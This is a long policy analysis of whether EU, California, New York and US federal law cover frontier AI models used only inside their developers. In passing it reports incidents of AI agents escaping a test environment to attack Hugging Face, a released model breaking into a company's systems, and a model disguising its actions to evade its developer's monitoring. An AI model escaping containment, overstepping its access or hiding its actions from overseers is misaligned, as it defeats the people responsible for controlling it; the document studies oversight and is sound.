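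This seems right about monitors but too sweeping about everything else. Public release is harder partly because a few of the millions of users will try thousands of prompts to get help with a weapon, and a company can't screen them as it can screen its staff. A model could therefore be safe enough to use inside the company but not to release. Anthropic believed this of Mythos Preview in April, when it judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". That judgement is less reassuring now that Anthropic has admitted its audits missed serious misalignment in later models.

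Patel also doubts that safety will be the main reason companies stop releasing models. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model, so a company leading the race might reasonably decide that customers are a distraction.

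### Research and the moment of release

One argument for starting legal duties at release is that developers train many models that fail or never leave an experiment, and reviewing each one would take reviewers away from more important work. The EU's legislators accepted part of this argument when they exempted research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A regulator who had spent the spring of 2025 assessing Meta's Behemoth, for example, would have been studying a disappointing model that the public could not use. But Meta had already used it to help train two models that anyone could download.

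Uncertainty about the risks was another reason to wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalled that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws. Good rules were hard to design because AI's radical effects had not yet arrived and nobody knew what form they would take. By June he thought those measures were not enough. The attack on Hugging Face the following month gave legislators a specific harm from an internal model to write rules about.

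Release is also a practical legal trigger because it seems to happen on a definite day that everyone can see. The start of internal use is harder to date, and the American laws leave the word "extensively" undefined. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. The company recorded 24 February as the day it opened an early version to staff for widespread use, six weeks before the announcement. Before opening it, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems. At least one developer, then, could identify the start of internal use and do something useful at that point with only a day's delay.

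The date of release was less clear. Anthropic writes in one part of the system card that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and in another that "the model has not been released". Both are natural ways to describe a restricted release. A law that applied only from release would need to define whether this kind of access counts, and a company might then arrange its partnerships to suit the definition.

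Reviewing a model on a single date is not enough in either case, because models keep changing. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's attack simulations was newer than the one AISI had tested before the announcement. Anthropic also later discovered oversights in the evaluations for the February review that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and put too much trust in monitoring of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped treating release as the centre of its own process. It renamed the system card's chapter on risk, previously titled "Release decision process", explaining that risk assessments also inform whether and how to continue training.

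### Trade secrets, thieves and private reports

Disclosure has drawbacks regardless of where research ends. Competitors might learn from a report on an internal model that an expensive training method works, or how far behind they are. Even advocates of disclosure concede that it could speed up competition and make models easier to target. Giving outside testers access also creates risks. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might be choosing its testers carefully to reduce "leak risk and bureaucratic drag".

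The risk of theft is serious, but it is also a reason against withholding a model. Criminals who want the abilities of a released model can pay for access and try to trick its safeguards, and a rival company can try to distill it. Neither can do this with an internal-only model, so stealing the weights becomes the main way to get it. A thief who succeeded would also escape any safeguards that run on the developer's own servers. An internal model becomes more valuable to steal as its lead over released models grows.

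Developers need strong security whether or not a regulator knows that a model exists. Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's abilities widely and still had to protect its weights. More recently it delayed the main stage of training for another model to allow more security work, its spokesperson told Mills. Amodei made a training delay public six days later, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

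A company can also disclose information privately before making it public. Software security has a long-standing convention for this, which Anthropic follows with the flaws its models find. The finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. This lets the maker start on a fix at once without giving attackers useful information in the meantime. An AI developer could report an internal model to a regulator on similar terms and publish a version later, when the details were less sensitive. This would answer most of the objection about trade secrets and much of the one about thieves, provided the regulator could protect its own files.

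The comparison fails because a software maker can test a reported flaw by rerunning the attack, while a regulator with a confidential report on an internal model has only the developer's description. VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's figures even when they were public. To check a confidential report properly, the regulator would need to use the model.

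## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model that stays inside the company

A regulator can require a company to let it use an internal model only if the law gives the regulator authority over that model. In the European Union, this authority would come from the AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces against developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, so lawyers have to interpret phrases that legislators wrote mainly for products, and they disagree about what those phrases mean.

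*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, contains the most detailed argument that the Act applies to models used only inside the company. Pistillo considers the objections at length and finds most of them unpersuasive, but still calls the question open.

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model plus the interface, tools and permissions that let it do things, such as a coding agent that can open files and run programs. The duties that matter most for a frontier developer apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is presumed to be in this category if it took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. According to the European Commission, providers must notify the Commission of the model, evaluate the model, reduce its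 systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

The Act's main rules for AI systems concern forbidden practices and high-risk uses such as hiring, so an agent that helps engineers write code would probably face few of them. Many of the high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Showing that the Act covers an internal system therefore achieves little unless the Act also covers the model inside it.

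The legal force of a phrase also depends on where it appears in the Act. The articles are binding. The recitals, numbered explanations at the front, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Much of this dispute depends on recital 97.

### Four routes into the Act

Article 2(1) sets the Act's scope. Pistillo finds four phrases in it that could reach internal use.

| Provision | What brings a company into the Act | Internal use it might catch |
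|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), "putting into service" | Supplying an AI system for its own use in the Union | A developer gives a coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office |
| Article 2(1)(a), "placing on the market" | First supplying a system on the Union market in the course of business | The same agent, if use in the developer's own business counts as commercial supply |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Using a system while located in the Union | Dublin staff use an agent that colleagues built in California |
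| Article 2(1)(c) | Running a system abroad whose output someone uses in the Union | A system in California produces research that Dublin staff rely on |

The strongest basis for applying the Act to an internal model is the term "putting into service". Article 3(11) defines it to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so legislators evidently foresaw that a company might build a system and keep it. The system must also be used for the purpose its provider intended, but a tool built for staff meets that condition as soon as staff use it. It is unclear how much use in the Union is enough. Use by an office in Dublin would seem to qualify, but it is less obvious that use by one Californian engineer visiting Paris would.

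It is harder to argue that "placing on the market" covers internal use. Pistillo points out that a commercial activity need not involve a sale, because the Act covers products supplied free of charge. A separate EU regulation, 2023/1115, also defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But he concedes that this reading leaves almost no difference between two terms that legislators chose to keep separate. Few people would say that a tool used only inside a company is on the market.

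The other two routes are easier to satisfy but may achieve less. Under the Act, a company that merely uses a system in the Union is a deployer, which has fewer duties than a provider. The output route has the widest geographic reach. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company whose automated research system runs entirely outside the Union but sends its results to European staff. The broadest reading would also cover a system whose only link to Europe was one useful memo emailed to Dublin, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

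### From the system to the model inside it

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it covers only placing on the market. The omission looks deliberate because systems and models are covered in the same sentence. A developer could therefore accept that its coding agent was a system put into service but deny that it had any duties for the underlying model, because that model was never placed on the market.

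Pistillo's best answer comes from Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. He argues that engineers make a system when they connect the model to the company's code and tools, and that the company puts this system into service when it gives it to staff in the Union. He concludes that the model then counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

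If this is right, few useful internal models would fall outside the Act, because a file of weights can do nothing until someone connects it to something. The European Commission's AI Act service desk gives the argument some support. It says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The agents that OpenAI's staff ran through the summer would fit that description.

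The weak point in Pistillo's argument is its reliance on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals can help explain what a rule means, but it does not let them contradict the rule. Pistillo himself relies on this limit to reject a broad research exemption that appears in Recital 109 but not in the articles. A developer could likewise object that his reading of Recital 97 adds a trigger that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out. He could reply that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means for a model inside a larger system. That seems the better view, since no article contradicts it, but a court might not accept it.

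He also argues that if general-purpose models fell outside the Act, it would cover an internal system built on a small specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable model, which would be backwards. This is a good reason to change the Act if it has this gap, but a weaker reason to think it doesn't.

### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also provides that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these do not affect anyone's rights and are not "essential" to a product or service that the company offers to others. A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings probably meets both conditions. One that ranks job applicants does not, because it affects the applicants' rights.

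A model that writes code for a product is harder to classify. A developer could claim that such a model is not essential, since its engineers could write the code by hand. That claim was more believable before companies such as OpenAI came to rely so heavily on AI agents.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give examples of placing a model on the market, such as selling access to it or offering it for download. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the examples also include using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU. This matches the recital, which exempts a model when neither condition is present.

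Pistillo quotes this example only as a model "used for internal processes", which suggests that the Commission counts all internal use as placing a model on the market. The conditions he omits mean that the guidelines support him less than he implies. They still support his main point, because they show that the Commission thinks a model can be on the market without any customer using it. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

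The recital then states that, because of the harm they could do, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". This sentence comes straight after the exception for internal processes, so it reads most naturally as a limit on that exception, which would cover a modest model that handles payroll but not a frontier model. Pistillo's memorandum does not use this sentence, although it is among the best evidence for his side.

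A developer would probably argue from the word "relevant" that no obligation is relevant until a model reaches the market. That reading would leave the sentence with no effect, which is a good reason to doubt the reading. But "always" has limits too, because the model still needs some connection with the Union and must meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes some models used for research.

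### Research on a model and research by a model

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks the Act can still cover internal use, because a company can put a system into service internally. On his view, the exemption applies to work done to get a model ready and ends when staff start using it for real tasks. His memorandum does not specify how much of that preparation is exempt, but Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the memorandum, places planning, initial training and later refinements all outside the Act.

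It is sometimes clear when a company has moved from preparing a model to using it, as when Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff for widespread use. But an engineer who repairs production code with a new model and reports its mistakes to the team that trained it is both using and testing the model. A developer that wanted to stay outside the Act could describe months of such work as testing.

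The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial that a provider deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data. OpenAI meant its hacking test to stay in a closed environment, so the agents' escape onto the internet was an accident during laboratory testing rather than a real-world test. The definition fits better when a developer knowingly gives a model under test access to the live internet.

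Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It concerns research that a model does, as opposed to research that people do on it. A frontier model that designs experiments and also drafts legal memos does not qualify, because science is not its only purpose. Under Recital 25, any other system used for research stays within the Act.

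The exemption is harder to apply when a company trains a version of its model only to do AI research. Whether it applies then depends on what counts as "scientific", which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish the two. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product and scaling up its manufacture, and companies doing it get less relief from REACH's rules.

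By this comparison, the Act would exempt small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, and models built for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network reaches its answers. It would not exempt a system that makes training runs more efficient or fixes weaknesses in the company's products. The Act would therefore cover an automated researcher used to build the next commercial model.

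The comparison has problems, and Pistillo raises several himself. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific, since discovering the Higgs boson required the Large Hadron Collider and the paper reporting it had about 3,000 authors. The EU's data protection law supports a broader definition of scientific research than REACH does, because it includes technological development and privately funded research. Purpose is also hard to determine when a theoretical idea about learning can become the design of the next product. Even so, a company whose main business is selling models would struggle to persuade a court that improving those models had nothing to do with products. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until its research is finished, might have more success.

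Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, contains a less familiar exclusion that may be more useful to developers. It leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The wording does not specify whether this means models being studied or models that do research. The exclusion adds little to Article 2(8) if it means models being studied. But if it means models that do research, a model used only to design its successors would not legally be a general-purpose model, however much computing power went into it, and the systemic-risk duties would never apply.

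That second reading would exempt the use that Stix and colleagues fear most. Recital 97 narrows it somewhat by limiting the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. In a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying nevertheless sees the definition as a structural gap in the law. She argues that legislators pictured a finished model that no longer changes, and made the duties to document, evaluate and secure it depend on its reaching the market. She accepts that other interpretations are possible.

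### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can comply in other ways. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk.

Signatories to the Code agree to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and the Code's definition of use includes use by the signatory itself. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory that followed these terms closely would assess a powerful model before its own researchers began to depend on it. It would also have to report any serious incident to the AI Office.

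The AI Office learns most of the detail from the Model Report, which the signatory must produce before it places a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, monitor or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, and whether other AI models will help. It is sensible to ask for this information about an internal model, but a company that never releases the model, and does not accept that internal use counts as placing it on the market, will not write the report.

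The Code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act does not cover. Pistillo warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers a model with the question of what duties a company has before it releases a covered model. Suppose two companies start using similar models internally in May. One plans to release its model in October, so it should already be assessing the risks. The other plans never to release its model and may think it has no duties under the Act.

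A company can also change its mind about releasing a model, as Meta seems to have done with Behemoth. If the Act does not cover internal use, a developer that found its model too dangerous to sell could avoid having to write a Model Report by never selling it.

### One model, first in California and then in Dublin

Suppose an American developer trains a model with well over 10^25 FLOP, builds it into a coding agent and does not intend to sell either.

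In January, only staff in California use the agent. This is the developer's own use, but it takes place outside the EU, so the agent has not been put into service in the EU. The recital's statement that systemic-risk models are "always" subject to the relevant duties doesn't change this, because a recital cannot give the EU jurisdiction over a model with no connection to Europe. If the agent's work goes to European colleagues, the output route might bring the agent under the Act, but probably not the model, since under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market only when the system around it is available on the market or in service. The developer therefore probably has no EU obligations for its model in January.

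If a developer gives its AI agent to its engineers in Dublin, who use it to maintain software for paying customers, the developer has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. Recital 97 treats the model inside that system as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes is difficult to claim because the engineers' work supports a product. The developer would have a better case under the research exclusions if the Dublin staff only ran experiments. For ordinary engineering work, the Act probably covers the model.

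This is a strange place for the law to draw a line, because giving staff in Ireland access to a model doesn't change the model. If it escaped from a data centre in California, it could attack a European hospital whether or not anyone in Dublin could use it. The developer could also try to avoid the Act by withdrawing its Irish staff's access, which wouldn't make Europeans any safer.

In June the developer uses the model as a teacher to train a student model, which it sells throughout the EU. The Act clearly applies to the student, but whether the student counts as a systemic-risk model depends partly on how regulators count the computing power used to produce it. The Commission's guidelines matter for the teacher. The student would not exist without the teacher, so using the teacher to produce it looks like an internal process essential to a product. On that reading, the Act could cover the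 teacher even if it had never been used outside California.

The developer could reply that the teacher was essential to making the student but not to providing it. After training, the developer could delete the teacher and customers would notice no difference. A model that checks every customer's request for signs of misuse is essential more directly, because the service could not run as designed without it. The guidelines' example doesn't show which sense of "essential" the Commission meant. If the developer has signed the Code and plans to keep using the teacher to improve the student, the student's Model Report should at least mention the teacher.

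### The AI Office starts asking

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two sums is the limit, so a company with €20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of €600 million. Only the evaluations and fines matter for internal-only models, because restricting market access has no effect on a model that its developer never meant to sell.

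The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 developers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu.

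The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best source of information about unreleased models.

By October the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests covered security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. That question concerns what happens inside a company, regardless of what its customers are using.

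The Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions do not prove that the Commission believes it has authority over internal-only models, since a regulator can ask about a company's testing to judge the models it sells.

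### The dispute over testing

Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts these incidents outside the Commission's authority. Their argument is strong for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing it and never planned to release it, which is close to what Article 2(8) describes. The outcome might depend on how the few employees with access had been using it. If they were already relying on it for other work, and some of them were in the EU, OpenAI had arguably put it into service before the test began.

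Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, starts from the same model but reaches a different view. She argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, and that developers cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". She thinks the question is especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens through internal deployment. Her conclusion is cautious, and Recital 97 supports it. It is also compatible with the lawyers' view of testing, since the Act could cover a model in internal use and still exempt the testing that preceded that use.

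Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part in the attack, so the notification does not show that OpenAI accepts any duties for its internal research model.

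Sol's involvement makes the Commission's task much easier. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but Sol was already on the market. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had also been released when it broke into a company's systems. The Commission could therefore investigate both developers over models they sell, without deciding whether the Act covers unreleased ones. If OpenAI's research model had attacked Hugging Face without Sol, the Commission would have had to rely on one of the disputed readings of the Act.

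Even a ruling that the Act covers internal-only models would leave the problem of checking what developers declare. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking them to enforce the Act fully, including through fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The developer of an internal-only model is also the first to decide whether there is anything to declare.

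Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month. If the Commission bases its cases on Sol and the released Claude models, it could fine both companies without deciding whether the Act covers OpenAI's research model.

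## What California, New York and federal law make a company report about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, explicitly mentions internal use and requires the largest developers to report on it to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. But the reports are only summaries, and the public cannot read them.

*SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists stricter provisions that were removed from the bill as its supporters tried to reduce opposition. Developers would have had to disclose their risk assessments of internal models to the public. Independent audits would have started in 2030, and the maximum penalty would have been $10 million instead of $1 million.

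### Who SB 53 covers, and what it means to deploy a model

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can pass 10^26 FLOP after its main training run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

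Nearly all the duties about internal use fall on large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue. This test sensibly spares start-ups, but it suits internal-only models badly because a company that sells nothing may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model far above the compute threshold and still not have to report to California on how it uses that model. It would have to report serious incidents, but it could not be fined under the law for failing to, because the fines apply only to large developers.

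SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. It also doesn't cover giving a model to the developer's own employees, however many there are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview was unclear about whether a restricted release counted as a release, but under SB 53 Anthropic had fairly clearly deployed the model, because the partners in Project Glasswing were using it on their own code.

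This definition determines what the public learns, because a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that never deploys a model doesn't have to publish a report. A company that kept a model internal but sold a derivative of it would have to report only on the derivative, and only if the derivative were itself a frontier model.

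The definition of catastrophic risk is wider because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it includes models that nobody outside the company has used. The risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

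### The framework that a company publishes

Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics for the framework, and several of them concern models inside the company:

- (a)(4): how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
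- (a)(7): how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- (a)(10): how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

These provisions require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but they set no minimum standard for the approach. That is a little weaker than the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) explanation, which was that a company must state in its framework what assessments and safeguards it has in place and why it considers them adequate. A framework also covers the company's frontier models in general, so a reader can learn how a developer says it treats internal models without learning that any particular one exists.

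The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the developer's voluntary promises binding but also gives its lawyers a good reason to keep them vague. The word "extensively", which Kwon and Casper criticised as undefined, is one example. A developer breaks no rule by leaving it undefined, but if a more careful developer wrote in its framework that extensive use begins when, say, a hundred employees have access, the state could hold it to that number.

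### The summaries that go to the state

Section 22757.12(d) is the only part of SB 53 that requires regular reports about internal use. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" without the office's agreement, as long as it communicates that schedule in writing.

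This duty could cover use by a small team, because it does not depend on the word "extensively". It applies only when there is an assessment to summarise. The statute requires a summary of "any" assessment, but it requires the assessment itself only indirectly, through the developer's duty to follow its own framework. If the framework provides for an assessment every six months, there may be nothing new to summarise in between.

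The office can do very little with what it receives. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports but not the summaries. The law gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment, question the staff who wrote it or test the model. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to employees who need to see them.

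The documents are kept secret because the legislature found that they could threaten public safety if they became public, and a description of how a powerful model evades its monitors might well do so. Unlike the convention for reporting software flaws, SB 53 does not provide for publishing the details later. The annual reports that the office must produce from January 2027 will cover incidents in anonymous and aggregated form, but the law does not require them to cover the summaries.

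A large developer that lies in a summary risks violating SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But false statements are hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When a model is used only internally, outside users and researchers cannot supply evidence that a statement about it is false.

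The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of the transparency reports on released models, but it is less persuasive for internal use, where most of the information goes to one office that may not pass it on.

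### Which incidents a company must report

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. Four kinds of event qualify:

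- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

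Under the first item, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best internal model and nobody got hurt, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report it, even though the thief could do harm with the model for years. METR put the danger of such theft first in its case for earlier oversight. The committee's analysis shows that limiting some categories to events that cause harm was another late concession.

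The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify either. State officials said it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. The only remaining category was deception, and breaking out of a test environment to look for answers is not obviously an attempt to deceive the developer.

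A less famous episode comes closer. In July OpenAI paused access to a model already in internal use after it had disguised its actions to evade the company's own monitoring, outside a hacking test. OpenAI had to report this only if the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company was the first to judge whether it did. A cautious developer would report such a case, but one that thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe could reasonably decide not to, and the state would probably never hear of it.

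Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### Employees as witnesses

When a model is used only inside the company that built it, employees are almost the only people who can contradict the company. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses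 it monthly updates on what they are doing about the complaint.

The law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer who works with the internal model every day and notices it behaving strangely might not. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but the final law does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments like these narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

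California already protects employees in general when they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place, so "illusion" is too strong. The engineer could safely report that the company was ignoring its published framework. The gap is for reports of dangers that break no rule, which may be common when each company writes its own framework. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, such as the employees' accounts that Mills collected in November.

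### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including "deploy" and "critical safety incident". New York, like California, therefore does not require companies to report a theft of weights that injures nobody. The two laws differ mostly in the powers they give the state.

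| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the office agrees |
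| Sharing summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack had qualified for reporting, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. New York's deadline also runs from when a company knows enough to have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by putting off a conclusion.

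New York's power to write rules may matter more. Its office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. For example, it could define "extensively" or specify what a summary must contain. California's emergency office has only a narrow power to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, so clarifying SB 53's vague wording would probably take new legislation.

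New York's registration requirement also applies to internal use. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

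The RAISE Act's coverage also depends on geography. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, while New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model on sale to New Yorkers would easily meet that test, but one used only by engineers in San Francisco, on servers in Texas, probably would not. New York would then have the same problem that the EU has with the developer that has no staff in Dublin.

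Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and includes the audit requirement that California dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. Because the framework has to cover internal use, the auditor may have to look at how the company handles unreleased models, but does not have to decide whether the company's models are safe.

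### Federal law

No federal statute requires developers to report on internal use. Some companies let a federal body test their models under voluntary agreements. The main proposal for a federal requirement is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part.

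The bill would let officials ask for a model's code, training data and weights, which is much more than the summary California gets under SB 53. But, as Kwon and Casper pointed out, the bill's ban on deployment applies only to release, and officials would have to know that a model existed before they could ask for it. California may soon hold summaries from which officials could learn that such a model exists, but SB 53 doesn't list those summaries among the documents the state may pass to the federal government.

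The White House has put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into replacing them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York enacted the final text of its law three months later. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company that built an internal model for the military under strict secrecy terms might not have to tell California anything about it.

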